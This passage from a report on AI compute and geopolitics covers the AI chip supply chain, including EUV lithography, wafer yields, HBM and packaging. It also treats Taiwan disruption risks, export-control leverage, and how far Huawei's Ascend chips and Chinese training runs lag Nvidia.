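Outsiders therefore mostly study small models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in the example. A single H100 can do that in about seven hours. Runs of this size are enough to learn a good deal about data and model design. But if some methods work well only at large scale, researchers outside the companies can't discover them and can't easily check what the companies say about them. Open-weight models help outsiders study finished systems, but are much less helpful for studying how training produces them.

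### Military use and government control

The clearest documented military use of large computers is simulating nuclear weapons in 64-bit arithmetic on machines such as El Capitan, but this is weak evidence of the military value of AI chips. Armed forces disclose much less about how they use AI.

CNAS argues that chips exported to China add to the compute that the Communist Party can use against American interests. Because China has so few chips, even one that goes to a harmless buyer may free another for a harmful buyer. This argument is plausible but hypothetical, and it is strongest for projects that need a great deal of compute, such as training a leading model or running thousands of AI agents at once. A military unit that only wants to run a downloaded model may need no more than a single rack of chips, which a country with a tenth of the world's AI compute can easily spare.

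The hacking tests give some public evidence about a capability with military uses. They show that American models were well ahead in July, and that by October a Chinese model had reached the level American models were at in June. The tests measure what the models can do, not whether any government has used them.

National totals also overstate what governments control, because most American AI compute belongs to companies. Pachocki proposes limits on loss to slow development until safety work catches up, but even these are limits developers would adopt themselves. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders first, but using such a power to take over a large part of the hyperscalers' capacity would disrupt services that businesses and government offices depend on.

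Governments can block a chip sale more easily than they can redirect a computing cluster, because they don't have to tell the chipmaker whom to supply instead. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia moved its production capacity at TSMC to newer chips for OpenAI, Google and other American customers, according to CNAS.

China's government has more influence over its companies and urges them to use Chinese chips, but it had not pooled their computing power when Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025. They calculated that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for more than 250 models like the one in the example. They thought the chips probably could not produce a leading model in practice, because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference and large Huawei clusters ran inefficiently.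 Chinese state media called the competition among these developers the "Hundred Model War".

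## How AI chips are made and which countries control each step

A lead in compute lasts only while new chips keep arriving, and no country can make a leading AI chip by itself. The B300s at the imaginary data centre outside Dublin, for example, are an American design made in Taiwan with Dutch and Japanese machines, and their memory came mostly from South Korea.

| Step | What comes out | Who leads | Time to add capacity |
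|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Files describing every layer of the chip | Nvidia (United States) | Two to three years for a new chip |
| Lithography | Machines that print the patterns | ASML (Netherlands), with all EUV machines | More than a year from order to delivery |
| Wafer fabrication | Silicon wafers full of processor dies | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% of the most advanced | Two to four years |
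| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory dies | SK Hynix (South Korea), more than half | Two years or more |
| Advanced packaging | A complete AI chip | TSMC, nearly all | One to two years |
| Server assembly | Racks ready for a data centre | Taiwanese companies, most | Often under a year |

The times for design, lithography, packaging and assembly are rough, as they depend heavily on the product and the size of the order.

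### Design

Nvidia's engineers first decide on the chip's architecture, which includes how many arithmetic units it has, which number formats they handle and how data moves between them. They describe the architecture in code, which design software turns into a physical layout. The B300's layout has 208 billion transistors. The software also simulates the chip, because a mistake found after manufacturing delays the chip by months. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell roughly three-quarters of this software. All three are American businesses, although the German company Siemens owns Siemens EDA.

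Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips. Broadcom does part of the design work for Google, and Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip do the same for Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, largely because of limits on what it can get manufactured.

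### Why only one company makes EUV machines

A factory builds a chip in layers. It coats a disc of very pure silicon, the wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, and then etches away or adds material according to the pattern. It does this dozens of times. The narrowest line it can print is roughly

line width ≈ 0.3 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The best of the older deep ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and an aperture of 1.35, so they print lines about 43 nm wide. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, which gives lines of about 12 nm. Process names such as TSMC's "4 nm" are labels and don't give the actual line width. A factory can get finer lines from the older machines by printing one layer in several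 passes, but each pass adds cost and another chance of error.

Light at 13.5 nm is difficult to produce. In ASML's machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns each one into a plasma that emits light at this wavelength. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it. After eleven reflections, only about 2% is left (0.7¹¹), so the light source must be extremely powerful and the mirrors smooth to within a fraction of an atom's width.

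ASML spent more than €6 billion and almost two decades developing EUV machines. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company in 2012, partly to fund the work. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. The market now has little room for a second supplier. ASML has been selling about 50 EUV machines a year at around €200 million each, almost all to five chipmakers, and a newcomer would have to spend billions before its first sale.

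The rest of the equipment market is less concentrated. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the first two. American companies have between two-fifths and half of the whole equipment market by value, Japanese companies about a quarter, and European companies, mainly ASML, about a fifth.

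### Why large dies are expensive

Dust and small flaws in processing ruin some of the dies on every wafer. If a wafer has D defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, a die with an area of A has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is

yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

The examples below assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which is plausible for an established process. They also assume a wafer price of $18,500, Epoch AI's estimate for a 4 nm wafer, the type used to make the B300. The die counts exclude dies that don't fit at the wafer's round edge.

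| | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies | Cost of each good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 1 cm² | 640 | 90% | 579 | $32 |
| One of the B300's two dies | about 8 cm² | 65 | 45% | 29 | about $630 |
| Both as a single die | 16 cm² | 27 | 20% | 5 or 6 | about $3,400 |

A die eight times as large costs about twenty times as much. This is one reason Nvidia builds the B300 from two dies, since a defect then spoils only half of the silicon. The other reason is that a lithography machine can print at most about 8.6 cm² in one exposure. Real yields are higher than those in the table because designers include spare arithmetic units and switch off the faulty ones.

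Large dies are especially hard to make in a factory that is still reducing its defect rate. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 74% of its phone chips would work, but only 9% of its large dies would. A company can therefore sell advanced phone processors at a profit years before it can sell AI chips at one.

### Who makes the most advanced wafers

Figures for Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips range from 62% to 92%. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, says Taiwan has 92% of the capacity for the most complex logic chips but makes only 18% of all semiconductors. (Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data.) Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of 5 nm and finer processes between 85% and 95%. A Bloomberg Economics study in Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%.

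The gap is partly due to when the data were collected and how plants are assigned to countries. ITIF's data are from 2022 and show no such capacity in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona plant now makes 4 nm chips, and it counts as American if plants are classified by location. But one plant can't account for thirty percentage points, so Bloomberg Economics probably also uses a wider definition of "most advanced". The higher figures are the better guide for AI chips because all four large American designers use TSMC.

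TSMC does not publish how many wafers it makes, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.08 billion from its 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm process. Dividing that by a price of $17,500 per wafer gives about 576,000 wafers. At the yield in the table, the Dublin site needs about 690 wafers, which TSMC makes in less than three hours at that rate.

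The four American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They could therefore get more by outbidding makers of phone and computer chips. That has become harder as AI chip designers move to the 3 nm process. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% by the end of the year, partly because the company put off maintenance, CNAS reports. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028.

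TSMC could have built more factories, but it spent less on capital investment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. Its chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand will last, and the company reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, which pay less but order more predictably. A factory without customers would be a disaster for TSMC, much worse than missing potential sales during a shortage.

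### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through them. The B300 has eight stacks of up to 12 dies each, which hold 288 gigabytes in total, twice as much as the H200. SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, sold more than half of the world's HBM in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was worth $9.5 billion in the third quarter. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of HBM in its quarter to August, about a fifth of that market.

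A stack works only if every layer bonds correctly, so losses multiply as layers are added. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks work (0.99¹²). At 97% per layer, only 69% do. The vertical connections also take up room on every die. Partly for these reasons, a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to CNAS. The 2.9 million gigabytes in the Dublin site's chips therefore use factory capacity that could have supplied 540,000 to 720,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Some memory prices rose more than sixfold in 2025.

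The memory companies were badly placed to meet such a jump in demand. They cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and they remember earlier slumps, which reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. They also can't rely on technical progress as they once did, because the amount of memory that fits on a given area of silicon has hardly grown for a decade.

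Epoch AI says the HBM shortage began in 2025 and expects it to last through 2027. The four American designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up two-thirds of the component cost of their chips. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

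### Packaging and servers

TSMC uses a process it calls CoWoS to place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board could carry. Nearly every major AI chip depends on CoWoS, because HBM is useless without enough connections to the processor. When packaging fails, both good dies and expensive memory can be lost.

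Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and analysts expect around 100,000 at the end of 2026. Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer capacity because the wiring is coarser than a processor's and doesn't need EUV machines. But packaging capacity is still scarce. If an interposer wafer holds about 15 B300s, packaging the Dublin site's chips would have taken seven hours of TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2025, compared with less than three hours for the processor wafers.

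In 2026 memory has limited total output more than packaging has, though packaging has been the tighter limit for some companies. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of a shortage of CoWoS packaging. Intel has a rival packaging process called EMIB. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) notes that Korean memory exports to Malaysia are rising, which fits reports that Intel is expanding a packaging plant there.

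Ordinary packaging, in which a company tests a die and seals it in a protective case, is a separate and much older business. China had 27% of the world's plants for assembly, testing and packaging in 2021, while the United States has less than 3% of capacity by revenue, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security Regarding Its Section 232* (2025). Neither figure helps much in judging who can package an AI chip, but the limited US capacity does matter because 4 nm wafers made in Arizona have had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

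After TSMC finishes a wafer, testing and cutting it takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and further tests take about eight more. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the chips on boards with CPUs, network equipment and cooling. They have plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. This work is easier to move than any earlier step, but for now much of it is done in Taiwan. Taiwan's AI-related exports to the United States were about six times as large in the second quarter of 2025 as three years earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. Those figures include some ordinary servers, because customs codes don't separate them from AI servers.

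### The three regions along the chain

| | United States | EU | China | Taiwan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Most leading AI chips and design software | Few AI chips | Huawei and others, mostly for the home market | Design services |
| Equipment | Deposition, etching, inspection | All EUV machines | Mostly tools for older processes | Little |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC and Intel in Arizona | Intel in Ireland | A restricted line at SMIC | About 90% |
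| HBM | Micron | None | Very little | SK Hynix, Samsung |
| Advanced packaging | Little | Little | Some, for Chinese chips | TSMC |

The United States controls the most valuable steps but depends on Asia for nearly every physical step between chip design and the data centre. Even Micron, a US company, makes most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Taiwan and Japan.

The EU is much stronger in some steps than in others. Besides ASML, it has successful makers of mature chips, such as Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, which supply cars, factory equipment and power systems. These chips use older processes, where reliability matters more than density, and experience in making them is hard to apply to AI processors. The EU's main leading-edge factory, Intel's at Leixlip, is near the imaginary data centre, but it makes Intel's own processors and could not have supplied the B300s.

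China has a large share of assembly and of mature chips, but export controls keep its one advanced foundry, SMIC, from buying EUV machines. China is the only one of the three trying to do everything at home. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that it wants to localise nearly every major segment of the chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone, because China has both a protected home market and vast production capacity, and that only a coalition could. For leading AI chips, such a coalition more or less exists already, since every important step is in the United States or a friendly country.

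Value is also concentrated in a few places. Five economies accounted for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors, according to *Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an OECD working paper with data up to 2018. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, from EconPol, counts nine core countries. Both papers cover all chips, so they understate how concentrated the AI chip supply chain is.

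### If Taiwan stopped supplying chips

War, a blockade or a large earthquake could interrupt production in Taiwan. Daniel Carey, a researcher at Epoch AI, compared how much shocks to the supply of semiconductors in general would hurt the United States and China, and modelled a Taiwan shock and an economic decoupling as special cases. He estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States.

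The calculation uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a household buys a washing machine. Its maker bought a control unit, and the maker of the control unit bought chips. To capture such indirect purchases, economists put the amount that each industry buys from each other industry, per dollar of its own output, into a matrix A. The total output needed to satisfy final demand f is then

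f + Af + A²f + A³f + … = (I − A)⁻¹f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The term f is what households, governments and investors buy, Af is what the makers of those goods buy, A²f is what their suppliers buy, and so on. The entry for semiconductors shows how much of the spending ends up with chipmakers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports $15.20 per $1,000 of spending for China and $5.70 for the United States in 2022. In 2016 the figures were $14.90 and $4.90, so China's was about three times as large.

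The $15.20 includes money that goes to Chinese chipmakers, and a blockade of Taiwan would not directly stop their factories. The ratio therefore measures exposure to chip shocks in general and could be different for a shock centred on Taiwan. The data also predate most of the AI boom. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. If three-quarters of the resulting chips went to the United States, they alone would add about $1.20 per $1,000 of American GDP. The ratio would then fall towards 2.2 if China's figure stayed the same.

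A chip shortage can do far more damage than the price of the chips suggests. ITIF cites a US International Trade Commission estimate that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. If the price of every chip rose by that much and buyers changed nothing, final purchases would cost only 0.34% more in the United States and 0.9% more in China. But this calculation misses most of the damage if buyers can't get chips at any price. In 2021, a shortage of chips costing a few dollars left carmakers with unfinished cars on factory lots and cost their industry an estimated $210 billion.

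Bloomberg Economics produced very different figures for a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. It estimated a first-year loss of $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, with losses of 11% of GDP in China, 10.9% in the EU and 6.6% in the United States. China's loss as a share of GDP is only 1.7 times that of the United States in this estimate. The two studies measure different things, since a war would also disrupt shipping, finance and trade in other goods, but in both China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States.

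For AI alone, a stoppage in Taiwan would probably hurt the United States more than China. At recent growth rates, the world adds about one and a half times its existing stock of AI compute every year. Nearly all of this new compute passes through Taiwan, and Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022. A one-year stoppage could therefore deprive the United States of more compute than it now has. China would lose much less, because it gets few of these chips and makes some weaker ones itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* urges Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan's suppliers to argue for stability. But if Beijing cared mainly about the AI race, that dependence could give it a reason to disrupt the supply.

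Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the supply chain makes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan less likely. TSMC's factories need Dutch and Japanese machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, so they would soon stop working if an invader captured them. If they could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, the argument goes, China would have a reason to seize them. This is convincing as far as the factories are a motive, but less so for a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons and is prepared to lose them.

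### How much leverage one step gives

Pham and Scholten argue more broadly that the amount two countries trade matters less than whether one sells something the other can't replace. Russia redirected its energy exports after 2022 with manageable disruption, but buyers of EUV machines couldn't take their orders elsewhere because there is only one seller. By this standard, the EU has the strongest single position in the supply chain.

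Using it would be difficult. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, and ASML can't replace the suppliers of the most important ones.

| Part | Supplier | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |
| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
| Light source | Cymer, which ASML owns | United States |

ASML's reliance on German suppliers doesn't weaken the EU's position, and those suppliers also depend on ASML. ASML is the only customer for Zeiss's EUV mirrors and owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. ASML's reliance on an American light source does weaken the EU's position, because the US government claims authority over exports of foreign machines that contain enough American technology, and can therefore obstruct a sale that the Netherlands would allow. ASML's machines print Nvidia's chips, but the chips contain no ASML parts, so the EU has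 no comparable power over Nvidia.

An embargo on new EUV machines would also work slowly. TSMC's existing machines would keep running, so the embargo would limit its growth long before it reduced its output. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would hurt TSMC sooner, but it would also hurt ASML's largest customers and the EU's own supply of AI chips. In any case, the Dutch government decides on the export licences, not the EU. The EU can probably use ASML to keep a country from producing advanced chips if the United States agrees, but it is hard to see how it could use ASML to get anything from the United States.

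Even a small market can give a country power over chipmaking. The semiconductor industry, worth $1 trillion, depends on specialty gases and chemicals, a business of roughly $5 billion a year, according to *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Helium and naphtha are also important to chip factories, and exports of both from the Middle East fell in April 2026 because of the conflict there.

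This kind of leverage lasts only until the buyer finds a substitute. AEI thinks that second suppliers, mineral reserves and some new capacity could greatly reduce China's hold on American chipmakers, although full self-sufficiency is unrealistic. Those measures might take a few years. Replacing ASML would probably take much longer, because a rival would need the mirrors, the light source and experience running them in factories.

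The threat of export controls gives buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled foreign equipment when they feared tighter American controls, and Beijing then pushed them to buy Chinese machines where they could (Fortune, 2025). American chip exports to China have fallen by 22% to 36% since 2020, but sellers in other countries made up much of the difference, according to *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026), an investment strategist's account of a European Commission study.

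Restricting sales to China also costs the sellers revenue. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and EU companies $15 billion. Long wrote the paper for ITIF to argue against export controls, and it models a sudden and total break that no government has proposed. Still, such a shift in sales is plausible for ordinary chips, because Chinese buyers can turn to Korean or European suppliers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so it would lose those sales without any rival gaining them.

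## China's own AI chips and how far they can replace imports

China's attempt to replace foreign AI chips depends mainly on three companies. Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment and helped design LineShine's processor, designs the Ascend AI chips. SMIC makes a growing share of their processor dies, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to supply the HBM. In a September 2026 comparison with Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider, because

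output = number of chips × speed of each chip

The average Ascend in that total is equivalent to about 0.6 H100s, and the average Nvidia chip to about 3.9. Huawei's output is therefore 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output is no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar figure in December 2025 using a different method. He assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, twice the number he thought likely, and still estimated that they would provide only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on the companies' announced chip speeds.

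Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which implies total Chinese production of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and, at recent growth rates, will add roughly 30 million in 2026. China would need about 3 million of those to keep a tenth of the world's stock, and its own chips can supply a little over a third of that.

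### Where Huawei gets its memory

Huawei can't get enough HBM for 1.5 million chips, so it uses several kinds of memory and builds a different product around each.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM acquired before 2026 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
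| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as a little under 0.8 of one. The smuggling figure is the least reliable, since Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips and calls it highly speculative.

The 950PR is for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's whole prompt. At this stage, many tokens share each read of the parameters, so slow memory matters less. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it intends for training and generating answers.

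Most of the foreign memory comes from a stockpile. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Chinese firms bought 13 million HBM stacks before American export controls took full effect, including 7 million from Samsung in the last month. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910C supplies almost two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in the table, and Huawei will have to replace nearly all of that share in 2027.

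CXMT is not yet ready to fill the gap. Wang, Xie and Patel (*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, 2026) assume that about 35% of its HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. In October, CXMT was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, with a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026, citing Reuters). In tests, the speed of CXMT's HBM3E was closer to that of the older HBM3.

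*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that late in November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the supplier. This casts some doubt on the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. But without those chips, Huawei's output would only fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.3%.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. It earned an operating margin of about 70% in early 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect it to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, partly because of government pressure. Meanwhile, Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September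 as memory costs rose.

### Smaller dies and weaker software

SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC is behind mainly because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one through 2030.

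Density is only part of the reason Nvidia's chips are faster. A B300 is about five times as fast as a 950 at 8 bits, partly because it has twice as much processor silicon. The remaining factor of two and a half comes from density, circuit design, clock speed and electrical power.

Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's, at about 4 cm² instead of 6.7 cm², probably because it could no longer count on TSMC. It had obtained TSMC dies for many of its earlier chips through a front company, but it expects SMIC to make most of the new ones. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives a yield of 14% for the larger die and 30% for the smaller. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get nearly four times as many good dies and about two and a half times as much computing power from each wafer. McGuire thinks the slower new chip may mean that Chinese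 factories are struggling, and that may be true, but making smaller dies is also a sensible way to use a poor process.

SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, while TSMC needs about three months for similar processes.

Software widens the gap further. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain of bugs and poor documentation. DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, although its specifications suggested nearly 80%. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

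CANN could improve quickly. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading developers keep finding its faults, and the chip shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to find the faults in Huawei's. Huawei has also added circuits to the 950 that support CUDA's style of programming.

### Why chip speed becomes the main limit by 2028

To separate the effect of memory from that of chip speed, Epoch AI considers only the Ascends that Huawei could build with Chinese HBM:

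compute produced = usable HBM × compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

The first row improves because CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, expand production and waste less of it. The second row gets worse because Nvidia's chips gain speed faster than Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

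Part of the change in the second row comes from a design choice. The Ascend 960, which Epoch AI assumes will be Huawei's main chip in 2028, is twice as fast as the 950DT but has three times the HBM (288 gigabytes instead of 96), so its compute per gigabyte is a third lower. Huawei could put less memory on each chip, but it would then need more dies from SMIC.

Huawei has moved the launch of one version of its 960 chip from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year (Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026)). This reduces its lag in chip speed. But if the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still limits production and the 960 keeps its 288 gigabytes, Huawei will get less total computing power from the same amount of HBM than if it kept making 950DTs.

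Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei to be 71 times in arithmetic but only 32 times in memory bandwidth, so Chinese chips should be more competitive for inference than for training.

### Larger systems, larger packages and stacked dies

Huawei compensates for slow chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, and every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. The system is rated at about 300 H100-equivalents, compared with 180 for an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that 42 such systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each, while the Nvidia rack draws somewhat more than 100 kilowatts.

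The next version, a SuperPoD due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can't give every pair a full-speed connection, so distant chips share links that may become congested, and software has to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Models made of many small "experts" suit this design because each chip can hold a few experts and exchange short messages with the others. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the design works. Supply is a more basic problem, because all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 (320,000 chips) would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

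Huawei also plans to double the speed of each chip with the 960 and again with the 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20%, so if the circuit design and clock speed stayed the same, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950. Each wafer would then yield fewer chips, and each packaging failure would cost more. Even then, the 970 would be about as fast as two H100s, and slower than a B300 from 2025.

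For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking processor dies. It has started with a 2026 phone chip, for which it reports 54% higher density, and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Large dies are much harder to stack. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of small phone dies work, but only 12% of 8 cm² dies do at the same defect rate. If the factory stacked untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone stacks and fewer than 2% of the large ones would work. Testing dies before bonding avoids much of this loss, but heat and power delivery also get harder to manage as dies grow. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

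### Horinger and the use of electricity

Huawei's Horinger data centre gives some idea of what these chips can do at scale. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026). Analysts judge when a building starts operating partly from satellite images, where spinning cooling fans leave coloured traces.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
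| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Time from clearing land to this capacity | 34 months | 16 months |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power but uses 18% as much electricity. (The times are not quite comparable, because xAI started with an existing building. The costs say little about efficiency, since both come to about $38 million per megawatt and so probably follow from the power estimates.)

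China can use more electricity. McGuire lists power generation among the parts of the AI industry in which China equals or surpasses the United States. At its present efficiency, Horinger would need about 2.3 gigawatts to match Colossus 2. But it would also need more computing power than Huawei will produce in all of 2026, and extra electricity can't make up for that shortage of chips.

It is unclear whether newer Ascends will need less power. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and a third as much as a 910C. Yet Epoch AI projects that a building due to open at Horinger in February 2028 will have 135 megawatts for about 76,000 950DTs, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The B300s at the hypothetical Dublin site need about 1.4 kilowatts each and have twice the memory bandwidth. Either one of the estimates is badly wrong or the building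 will use much less power than planned.

### Training large models on Chinese chips

Blablová and Rahman counted 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% of which were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared only in January 2024.

Since then, Chinese developers have attempted much larger runs. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. With 35 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives

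6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham examined whether this was plausible. Meituan had disclosed that its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. He estimates that the run took about 33 days. The Dublin site's 10,000 B300s would need about 12 days for the same run at 40% of their rated speed. Meituan reports no serious failures but does not disclose how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips. LongCat scores well below the leading models on tests.

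The evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips is weaker. DeepSeek optimised the model for Ascends, and Reuters reported that it used them for part of the training. In a leaked talk with investors, its founder reportedly mentioned 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek used them for pretraining. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

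Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five Huawei Ascends in inference and eight to ten in training. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 might take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. The Horinger data centres could train it in about 15 days under the same assumptions, if all their buildings worked as one cluster.

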